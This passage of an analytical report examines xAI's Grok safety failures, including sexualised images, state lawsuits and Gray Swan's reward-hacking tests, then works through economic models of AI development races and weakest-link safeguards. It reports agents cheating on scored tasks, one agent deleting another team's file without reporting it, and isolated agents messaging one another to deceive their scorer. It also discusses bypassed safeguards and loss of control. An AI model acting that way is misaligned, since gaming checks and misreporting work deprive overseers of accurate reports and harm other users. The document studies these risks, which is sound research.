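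Official figures for the number of images are imprecise. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that when California opened an investigation, the state's attorney general alleged that users had made "thousands" of sexualised images of women and children in the previous two weeks. That indicates an order of magnitude at best and puts no upper limit on the total.

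It is also unclear when, or whether, the episode ended. xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. In January, X announced changes meant to prevent users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that these statements were false or misleading, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. New Mexico, which sued in December 2026, describes the behaviour on X in the present tense in passages quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

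xAI blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool. It says it tightened its protections promptly and reports offenders to the police, and it calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent. The states blame Grok's design, and Virginia alleges that xAI instructed Grok in its published system prompt to "assume good intent" and stated there that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. Virginia also alleges that xAI promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, while most large developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images.

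In May and July 2025, xAI could say it had not approved the instructions at fault or no longer wanted them. It cannot use that excuse here if Virginia quotes the prompt correctly.

### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

The newest evidence concerns Grok's behavior as an agent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished instead of doing it properly. The agent may tamper with the program that scores its work or cross a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

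| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run.)

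Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates are least precise if a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, because the repeats then add no information. In that case, the standard error for Grok 4.7 is √(0.509 × 0.491 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 71%. That range is too wide to tell whether Grok 4.7 cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, or more than the worst of the open-weight models. The gap between Grok and the leading models remains, since on the same assumption the range for Gemini 4 Neon only reaches about 19%.

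Google appears at both ends of the table, which makes it hard to sort companies into careful and careless ones. Its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, so one behaves fairly well while another does worse than Grok. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. Its result is still useful because xAI's own results had favoured Grok. In July, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 made fewer false claims about finished work than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two tests cover different behaviour and different versions of Grok, so both results can be correct. But a buyer who had read only xAI's card would have expected a better result than 50.9%.

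### Investigations and lawsuits

Foreign governments reacted first. In July 2025 Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans because of the images, and other countries opened investigations or widened existing ones.

In the United States the pressure has come mainly from the states. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and then ordered xAI to stop. The order alleged breaches of state laws on nonconsensual sexual images, sexual images of minors and unfair business practices, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Arizona also opened an investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*,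 from the D.C. Attorney General's office, describes a joint letter signed by the attorneys general of more than 25 states. The attorneys general asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also asked for a setting that would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content.

The lawsuits followed more slowly. Baltimore sued in March, alleging that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use while it flooded X with such material. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the city's lawyers as saying that Baltimore was the largest city to have sued over the images. In July xAI itself sued a user, accusing them of turning ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf) calls this one of the first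 such suits by a technology company. The suit fits xAI's position that the people who type the requests are to blame.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits the companies made from the violations.

New Mexico's suit of 1 December goes further, because it names Musk as a defendant alongside the companies. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, both adults and children, without their knowledge. It also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to producing such material. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement gives no dates for these warnings. The dates could matter a good deal, because a company that launched a product after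 its own testers had objected would be in a worse position than one that heard the complaints later. New Mexico is asking for $5,000 per wilful violation, and for profits.

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who had worked on the later stages of Grok's training, sued over his dismissal. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) summarises the complaint. Kim says he warned the company's leaders that weak safeguards could lead to discriminatory behaviour and the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership. He mostly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. xAI had not responded publicly when Mullick wrote. Kim is now president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, so he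 has a professional interest in the subject as well as a personal grievance. Neither makes his allegations false, but no court has tested them yet.

### Whether the punishment was enough

Investors still put $20 billion into xAI in January 2026, while the controversy over the images was growing, though rounds of that size take months to negotiate and some backers may have committed before it began. The price SpaceX paid for xAI a month later is weak evidence of the market's opinion, since Musk led both companies.

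SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public when Kim sued, but any effect of the scandals on its value would be very hard to detect, because xAI made up about a fifth of the combined company at the merger price. If the scandals had cut xAI's value by a tenth, SpaceX would have lost about 2% of its value, less than it might gain or lose on news about a rocket.

The effect on customers is no easier to measure. Willison warned in July 2025 that self-inflicted mistakes of this kind do not build trust among developers, and some businesses presumably stayed away. Google Cloud nevertheless later offered several Grok models to its customers. The bans temporarily reduced xAI's access to ordinary users in two countries. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard protections to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new people. If that is true, the company could benefit within weeks and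 not face the consequences until a year later.

The size of any fines will depend on how the courts count violations. To win $200 million, just 1% of what xAI raised in January, New Mexico would have to prove 40,000 wilful violations at $5,000 each, and Virginia would have to prove 80,000. Dozens of images would fall far short of that, but the total could grow quickly if a court counted every misled consumer as a violation. An order to redesign the product, or a judgment against Musk personally, might worry the company more than the fines. The three state suits were only days old at the start of December, so none had yet led to a penalty for xAI.

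Judging by its record, xAI faced consequences severe enough to make it clean up after failures but not to make it careful beforehand. After each episode it changed something: it published prompts, added a review step, and restricted image editing. Its reported results against misuse were also far better by July 2026 than a year earlier. But each change followed public anger and was mostly confined to the fault that had caused it. Less than six months after apologising for MechaHitler, the company released an image tool that caused a larger scandal. A heavy judgment in 2027 could make xAI, and any rival tempted to follow it, more careful.

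### Content moderation or catastrophic risk

None of these episodes killed large numbers of people or brought an AI system close to escaping human control. People disagree about whether the episodes are evidence about such dangers, including in the comments under the July 2025 test of Grok 4.

One commenter objected to confusing existential risk with "brand safety", which means avoiding embarrassing output. On this view, a model's danger depends mainly on how capable it is. Any underlying language model can produce hideous text, and the training that hides this does little to stop a future system from seizing power. Refusals might even do some harm, since researchers may want strictly obedient models to help them supervise other AI systems, although the commenter was unsure whether refusals help or hurt in this respect. The commenter thought Musk should be criticized for building frontier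 models at all.

The worst incident at a more careful company lends this some support. OpenAI's newest model has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Yet OpenAI's agents were behind the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Polite chatbots had not protected anyone from that. (The agents were earlier models than the one in the table.)

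The main reply in the same comments starts from xAI's own position. In August 2025 xAI said that safeguards, rather than any lack of ability, kept Grok 4 from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Its defender called such measures theatre, but xAI had said they worked. If the safeguards were weak, the company had failed at a basic safety task it had set itself.

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that bypassing the weapons and hacking safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the tests. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards do not always work. In spring 2026, US government investigators got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack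 Plans* (2026).

Some of these episodes reveal more than others about the risk of catastrophe. The antisemitic posts and the sexual images did the most visible harm and show a lot about what xAI was willing to release, but a company could be lax about content and still guard dangerous capabilities well. The "white genocide" replies did much less damage but may be more worrying, because someone inside xAI rewrote the instructions of a system with a huge audience in the middle of the night, without approval. If a much more capable system had the same gap in its controls, one employee could use it for sabotage or private ends.

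Gray Swan classifies its cheating test under loss of control. Cawley (2026) quotes the reasoning in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which is that an agent that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when much is. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 that supports this link, finding that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The link is still an inference from small offences to large ones, and one could draw the same inference about Google from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

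Much of the record also dates from 2025, and the company has changed since. Musk's co-founders, including the one Kim blames, had all left before Grok 4.7 came out.

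## The weakest-link model of a technology race

The idea that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone comes from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that people share whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists traditionally treated the supply of such a good as the sum of what each person contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) showed that other rules are possible and that people behave differently under them.

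Suppose three people contribute 2, 5 and 8 units. Under the sum rule, everyone enjoys 15 units. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone enjoys 2, the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, everyone enjoys 8, the largest. The best-shot rule suits problems where one success is enough, such as the search for a cure.

When contributions add up, people can free ride by giving less and enjoying what others provide. The temptation is greater under the best-shot rule, because anyone who expects somebody else to make the biggest effort can do nothing. It is smallest under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who gives less than the others reduces what everyone gets by the full shortfall, and nobody else can make it up. Hirshleifer concluded that people supply weakest-link goods considerably better than ordinary public goods, and thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish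 behaviour.

Contributions still have a ceiling. For two people, it is the most that the less willing one would ever give, according to Hirshleifer's 1985 correction, also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*. If one would give up to 4 units and the other up to 6, both give 4. The more willing person would like both to give more, but a fifth unit from one person alone adds nothing.

Experiments supported the ranking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free rode least when the smallest contribution determined the outcome. But group size matters a good deal. In later experiments, pairs coordinated well, while groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the lowest level available.

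In Hirshleifer's model, a person who is the weak link lowers their own safety along with everyone else's and gains only the effort they save. A careless AI developer may also gain an advantage over its rivals, which could explain why it would accept the risk to itself.

### Restraint that costs a chance of winning

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds that advantage. The paper opens in 1942, when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, but he agreed to go ahead once a calculation put the chance at slightly under three in a million. Polborn asks how much risk people like Compton will accept when a rival is working on the same weapon.

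In this model, N developers each build a version of the same technology. Each chooses a number x for how loose its restrictions are, and a higher x makes for a stronger product. The technology causes a catastrophe for everybody if any developer's x reaches a certain threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is. The probability of catastrophe, F, therefore depends only on the highest x that any developer has chosen, which is the weakest-link rule applied to restraint.

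If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α ÷ (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The number α measures how much the contest favours the stronger technology. If α is close to zero, the winner is almost random. With two developers and α = 3, a developer that is 20% looser than its rival wins about 63% of the time. If α is very large, the loosest developer is almost certain to win. The formula can also represent each developer's share of a market instead of its chance of winning the whole market.

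Polborn sets the payoff from a catastrophe at −1, the payoff from surviving but losing at 0, and the payoff from winning at π. So π measures how much a developer values victory relative to avoiding catastrophe. A developer with π = 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk only if it raised the chance of winning by at least ten points. Compton's first reaction corresponds to π = 0. A developer with π = 1 would take an even bet between victory and catastrophe, and Polborn assumes that almost nobody would.

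Each developer's expected payoff is then

(1 − F) × (its chance of winning) × π − F.

Now take a developer that is more careful than its laxest rival. Say it has set x at 80 while the rival is at 100, with α = 3. It wins about 34% of the time. If it loosens to 100, it wins half the time, and the risk of catastrophe doesn't change at all, because the rival had already set it. So it loosens. The same reasoning applies to anyone below the top, however much they fear a catastrophe, and in any stable outcome all the developers end up equally loose. (A stable outcome here is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone.)

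A common level is stable if no developer wants to leave it. None wants to drop below it, for the reason just given, but a developer that goes above it improves its own odds while raising the risk for everyone, itself included. The developer with the highest π is the most tempted to do this. If even that developer prefers to stay put, so do all the others. Which levels are stable therefore depends only on the preferences of this most reckless developer.

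That conclusion is stronger than the familiar worry about a weakest link. Polborn assumes that the loosest developer sets the risk for everyone, so the model cannot be evidence for that claim. Polborn then uses the model to derive that careful developers will abandon their care to match the loosest one.

### Two developers, worked through

In Polborn's example, the probability of catastrophe rises linearly with x, up to a maximum. Suppose α = 3 and two developers, both with π = 0.1, have settled at a level where the risk is 6.7%. One of them considers going 1% looser.

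If one developer loosened its safety standards slightly, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.75 percentage points. Multiplying that by the prize's value, π = 0.1, and by the 93.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives an expected gain of 0.0007. The risk of catastrophe would rise by about 0.067 percentage points. In a catastrophe the developer would lose 1 plus its expected half share of the prize, or 1.05 in all, so the expected loss is also 0.0007 and cancels the gain. At any lower level of risk, the gain would exceed the loss and one of the developers would loosen its standards.

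In general, a common level can last only if

[(N − 1) ÷ N²] × απ ÷ (1 + π/N) ≤ ε,

where π belongs to the most reckless developer and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when everyone's limit moves up by 1%. When risk rises in a straight line, ε is simply the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival. Solving for the lowest risk that meets the condition gives

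catastrophe probability = 1 ÷ (1 + [N² ÷ (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) ÷ (απ)]).

With N = 2, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the second term in the denominator is 4 × 1.05 ÷ 0.3 = 14, so the answer is 1/15, or 6.7%.

If a developer whose π is 0.5 replaces one of the two, the term falls to 4 × 1.25 ÷ 1.5, about 3.33, and the risk rises to 23.1%. The other developer now faces more than three times the risk, although its preferences have not changed. If it refused to follow and imposed the strictest limits while its rival's limits stayed the same, the risk would remain 23.1% and it would also give up its chance of winning.

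The steepness of the line does not appear in the formula, so if each step of loosening became twice as dangerous, the developers would stop half as far along and face the same probability of catastrophe. The contest parameter α matters much more. Raising it from 3 to 30 increases the risk for two developers with π = 0.1 from 6.7% to 41.7%. Polborn shows that for any positive π, there is some α beyond which the only stable outcome is for everyone to drop all limits.

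A lone developer, by contrast, wins whatever it does, so loosening its safety precautions would add risk without any gain, and it stays at a completely safe level. This is true whether π is 0.5 or 0.1. In the model, then, a reckless developer is dangerous only when it has a rival to race, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to a real company whose failures had little to do with any rival.

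The figures above are also the best case. Once all the others have dropped their limits, a developer gains nothing by keeping its own, so complete recklessness is always stable. In the straight-line example, every level between the formula's answer and the maximum is stable too. Hirshleifer thought people would settle on the best stable outcome, and Polborn notes that they will if they move in turn rather than all at once. The experiments with large groups give less reason to expect that outcome.

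The model has an implication for xAI that Polborn does not draw. Suppose a reckless developer has pulled a careful one up to 23.1%, and then reforms or leaves the market to a developer with π = 0.1. The old level of 6.7% becomes possible again, but 23.1% also remains stable because neither company gains by tightening first. A developer could therefore do lasting damage to industry standards even if it later improved.

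### Whether more competitors make it safer

Polborn concludes from the formula that adding competitors beyond two makes the best outcome safer, or at least no more dangerous, as long as no π exceeds 1. No developer survives a catastrophe, however many there are, but with more competitors a little extra looseness is less likely to decide who wins. With α = 3 and π = 0.1, the formula gives 6.7% for two developers and 4.5% for five.

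But the formula shows only that no developer gains by going slightly looser. One might still gain by going a lot looser, and with five developers this makes the formula's level unstable. If all five stay at that level, each gets a payoff of −0.0258. If one goes 20% looser, its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 30%, the risk of catastrophe rises from 4.5% to 5.4%, and its payoff improves to −0.0254.

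Polborn states a full condition, which requires that no move to a looser level, however large, leave a competitor better off than staying put. The proof about the number of competitors instead uses the formula for small changes. The table compares the two for π = 0.1. The formula columns follow Polborn; the others are recalculated from the full condition and do not appear in the paper.

| Developers | α = 3, formula | α = 3, full condition | α = 30, formula | α = 30, full condition |
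|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

In these examples, adding developers still lowers the risk. At least where the contest is decisive, though, the reduction is smaller than the formula predicts. Going from two developers to ten cuts the risk by about a sixth instead of half. These examples do not replace the general proof.

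Adding careful companies also does little to offset a reckless one. With five developers and α = 3, the full condition gives 4.7% if all of them have π = 0.1, and 18.1% if one of them has π = 0.5 instead. The four careful developers lower the figure somewhat from the 23.1% for a pair, but the fifth still accounts for most of the danger.

### When the careful need not follow

In Polborn's model, developers all end up equally loose on safety because loosening harms a developer only by raising the risk of catastrophe, and a stricter developer can loosen to the level of the loosest one without raising that risk. The argument is weaker if loosening has any other drawback for the developer.

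If the careful developer in the pair at 23.1% is 1% stricter than its rival, closing that gap would raise its chance of winning by about 0.75 points, or about 0.58 points after allowing for the chance that nobody survives, and would add nothing to the risk. That gain is worth about 0.58% of the prize. If the harm from lost customers, legal trouble or resignations would be greater, the developer does better to stay stricter. Polborn discusses a version in which x is an expensive investment. Developers that value winning about equally still choose the same level, but those that value it considerably less may choose a lower one.

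Restraint can also have its own benefits. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the ordinary reasons companies have for making safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators may step in. They warn that these incentives look weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is. They also observe that the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit.

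Actual developers do not look equally lax. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's newest model cheated far less often than xAI's Grok 4.7. This gap doesn't refute Polborn, because cheating rates measure how a model behaves, not how strict its maker chose to be. But it is what one would expect if some companies had their own reasons for restraint.

Such costs and benefits lead the careful developer to keep its standards, but by assumption the least careful developer still determines the risk of catastrophe. Its laxity would then endanger everyone, even though it wouldn't lead other developers to lower their standards.

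### Races in which the laxest developer matters less

Other models of the same race start from different rules about whose care counts, and they give a lax developer a different role.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the others stop. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

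A reckless team that loses this race does no direct harm, but it can still push the leader to cut safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by "enmity", a number that runs from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At half that enmity, the risk is 40%. The second team affects this choice through how close it is to the leader. Every team has the same enmity, so the result does not depend on one team being more reckless than the rest.

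In this model, extra teams usually increase the risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − μ/(enmity × number of teams), or zero if that is negative. With μ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough compared with cutting corners, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

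*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contrasts most directly with Polborn's earlier result on the number of competitors. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) In the paper's model, firms divide limited money and computers between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts more of them to speed and raises the risk of disaster, so the earlier result does not carry over to this model.

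They also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The pair in Polborn's first example are in the same position. At a risk of 6.7%, each has an expected payoff of −0.02, compared with 0.05 in a completely safe contest.

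The two models also differ on what a single careful firm can achieve. In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too in response, and all of them may end up better off. In Polborn's model, a firm that tightens its safety standards alone changes nothing while the others stay where they are. At most, its example helps the industry find the best stable level, which is still set by the most reckless firm's π.

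Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models roughly how much one company's restraint reduces risk when risks add up across companies. In the model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each devotes half its computing power to making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as illustrative. If one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of computing power for this work only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low level would bring the risk to 6%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes directly from having one fewer source of danger, since on Gan's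 assumptions the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not react.

That is much less than the industry could achieve together, but it is not zero. In Gan's model, a lax developer undermines its own share of the safety effort and discourages some of the others' effort. Gan applies the model to the White House accord that xAI signed in September 2026 and finds that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. The 27% figure deserves little weight because it depends on the assumed prize, starting risk and speed of progress.

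In Polborn's basic model, everyone chooses once, at the same time. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which helps restraint in some circumstances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. The risk begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, neither will race forever, because each has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

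In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint survives partly because a firm that abandons it cannot build much of a lead before its rival sees and responds. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, abandoning restraint becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. But their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond seems more realistic for a race that lasts years, and under that assumption a developer's secrecy is itself a problem.

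### What would have to be true of xAI

Polborn's model describes xAI only if xAI is the most reckless developer in the model's sense, meaning the one with the highest π. The company's record of missed deadlines, broken limits and weak filters does not establish this. A company can be lax because it values winning very highly, but also because it is disorganised or thinks the danger is small.

The last of these has much the same effect as a high π. Suppose a developer with π = 0.1 believes the risk is half what it really is. In the two-developer example, it will accept a risk that it believes is 6.7% but is really 13.3%. A model of deliberate choice explains little about disorganisation, such as when an employee rewrote Grok's instructions in the middle of the night without anyone at xAI weighing the odds of winning. Musk's own statements, if taken at face value, suggest that π is not high.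 He signed the 2023 pause letter, and Fudenberg and Koh list him among the industry leaders who supported slowing frontier development in September 2026.

Laxity would also have to make xAI stronger. The model represents this effect with α, which probably differs from one safety measure to another. Skipping months of testing gets a model to market sooner. A chatbot that refuses less may attract some users, and Virginia alleges that xAI hoped its "spicy mode" would do so. It is hard to see what competitive advantage xAI gained from the antisemitic posts of July 2025 or from publishing a system card six weeks late, and rivals have no reason to copy lapses that bring no advantage.

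Even a real head start may be worth less than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that companies which enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and spending, and that this sometimes outweighs the benefit of being first. They add that the AI race may have no end point. In that case, a company that loses one round does not lose everything, so α for any single release could be modest.

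A rival will adjust to xAI's choices only if it notices them and regards xAI as a serious competitor. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports the idea that people who are behind take more risks, which suggests that companies look mainly at whoever is ahead of them. If so, OpenAI's choices might influence xAI more than xAI's choices influence OpenAI.

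The developers in Polborn's model differ only in what they want and how loose they choose to be. They have equal talent, data and computing power, so the loosest has the most powerful product. In reality, a very lax developer can be a year behind, and its weakest product may then be less dangerous than a rival's well-guarded best one. A developer can also become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Grok 4.20 lied far less in xAI's tests than earlier models but was much easier to hijack. Polborn also leaves out any outside body that could punish a developer for loosening, although regulators in several countries can punish xAI.

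The model's most important assumption is that one developer's failure would harm everyone, however careful the others had been. This is true of some AI dangers but not others.

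## Which risks the least careful developer sets, and how capable it must be

Unlike much other safety work, refusing to help with weapons or hacking is close to a weakest-link good, because malicious users can pick the laxest model that is capable enough for the job.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort AI safety work by how contributions combine, using much the same rules as Hirshleifer. They put basic safeguards and monitoring under the weakest-link rule and compare them to disease control, because an outbreak can start in any country that fails to look for it. Shared standards for testing models depend on the combined effort of many parties. They put research breakthroughs, such as a way of proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, under the best-shot rule.

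Much safety research advances through small findings that accumulate, so the sum rule often fits it better than the best-shot rule. Under either rule, a laggard does little harm to the other developers. If xAI did no safety research, the industry would lose only xAI's share.

Public information about risk also adds up across developers, but no company can fully replace another's contribution. When xAI published Grok 4's test results six weeks late, outsiders could not use OpenAI's and Google's system cards to assess Grok 4's knowledge of viruses. A developer that lags in disclosure withholds only its own information, but that may be the information outsiders most need.

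### When one failure is enough

Preventing loss of control may also be a weakest-link good, if a single runaway system could do irreparable damage. Even then, the worst developer may not be the only one that matters.

Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% chance per year of a disastrous failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer's risk rises to 10%, the total rises to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 13.5%, and that developer accounts for most of it. If the other four then let their own risk rise to 5% each, the total nearly doubles, to 26.7%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, it would have been 10% in both cases.

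The strict rule holds in Polborn's model because all its developers share one hidden threshold. Real developers use similar methods and may share blind spots, so their failures are probably not independent either. Reality likely falls somewhere between a single shared threshold and full independence, so careful developers have good reason to stay careful whatever xAI does.

One failure may also not be enough. People might contain an escaped system, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and their chances would depend partly on how well the careful companies had prepared.

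### Objections to the sorting

Treating refusals as a weakest-link good assumes that malicious users will try another company's model when one refuses. Determined users will, but impulsive or unskilled ones may give up after one refusal. If they do, each company's refusals prevent some harm regardless of what its rivals do.

Grok made the fake sexual images of early 2026 far easier to produce because the tool was built into X. Strict weakest-link reasoning does not account for how much this convenience can matter. It implies that Grok added nothing, because software for making such images had existed for years.

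Blomquist and colleagues raise a political objection to treating AI safety as a global public good, because doing so may dilute the responsibility of the few companies and governments that control advanced AI. Talk of a weakest link carries a similar risk, because it lets the leading developers blame somebody else.

They also warn that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate, but work on reliability is not, because a more reliable model is also more useful. Sharing reliability research with a lax developer might improve its models' capabilities faster than its safeguards.

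### The capability condition

A lax developer can add to a particular harm only if its model is capable of helping with it. For each harm, then, the effective safeguard is the weakest one among the models that have the necessary capability:

effective safeguard = lowest sᵢ among all models with capability cᵢ ≥ c,

where sᵢ is the strength of model i's safeguards and c is the capability that the harm requires.

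Suppose three models score 60, 54 and 40 on a scale of hacking skill, and their safeguards stop 95%, 50% and 10% of malicious requests respectively. If an attack requires a score of 57, only the strongest model is capable enough, so the effective safeguard is 95%. If it requires 50, the attacker can use the middle model, and the effective safeguard falls to 50%. If it requires only 35, the attacker can use the weakest model, so the effective safeguard is 10% and the middle developer's lax safeguards add no further risk.

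A developer's lax safeguards therefore matter only for harms that its models can help cause and that no model with weaker safeguards can. The range of such harms changes with every model release. A lax developer stops adding to the risk of a given harm once an open-weight model can help cause it, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

Suppose the leading developer's model reaches the capability that some attack requires at month 0, and its safeguards hold. Grok reaches the same capability at month 4, but attackers can bypass its safeguards. An open-weight model reaches it at month 9. Attackers would have a usable model from month 9 whatever xAI did, but Grok's weak safeguards give them one five months earlier.

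If attackers make two serious attempts a month and Grok's safeguards stop half of them, five of the ten attempts in those five months succeed. Some of the successful attackers would otherwise have given up, so the harm they cause is entirely due to Grok. Others would have waited for the open-weight model, so Grok only brought their attacks forward. The earlier attacks still do extra damage if defenders are using the time to prepare, because Grok has cut their warning from nine months to four.

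The five months would shrink if other models arrived sooner. If a second lax developer reached the same level at month 6, only two months would be due to xAI alone. If the open-weight model came out before Grok, xAI would add no time. xAI could also shorten the period by strengthening its filters or banning accounts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The length of the interval does not measure how bad the harm is. An attack with an engineered pathogen in month 5 would be just as deadly even if an open-weight model would have made such an attack possible in month 9.

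### How long open-weight models take to catch up

For hacking, the real lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is somewhat shorter than the nine months in the example. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for closed and open-weight models that performed alike. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the most capable models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months when it included tests on simulated networks. The lag was six to ten months in 2025.

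The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result in October 2026 for Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the closed models in hacking, according to its *Open-weight models*.

A few months can matter a great deal to defenders. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

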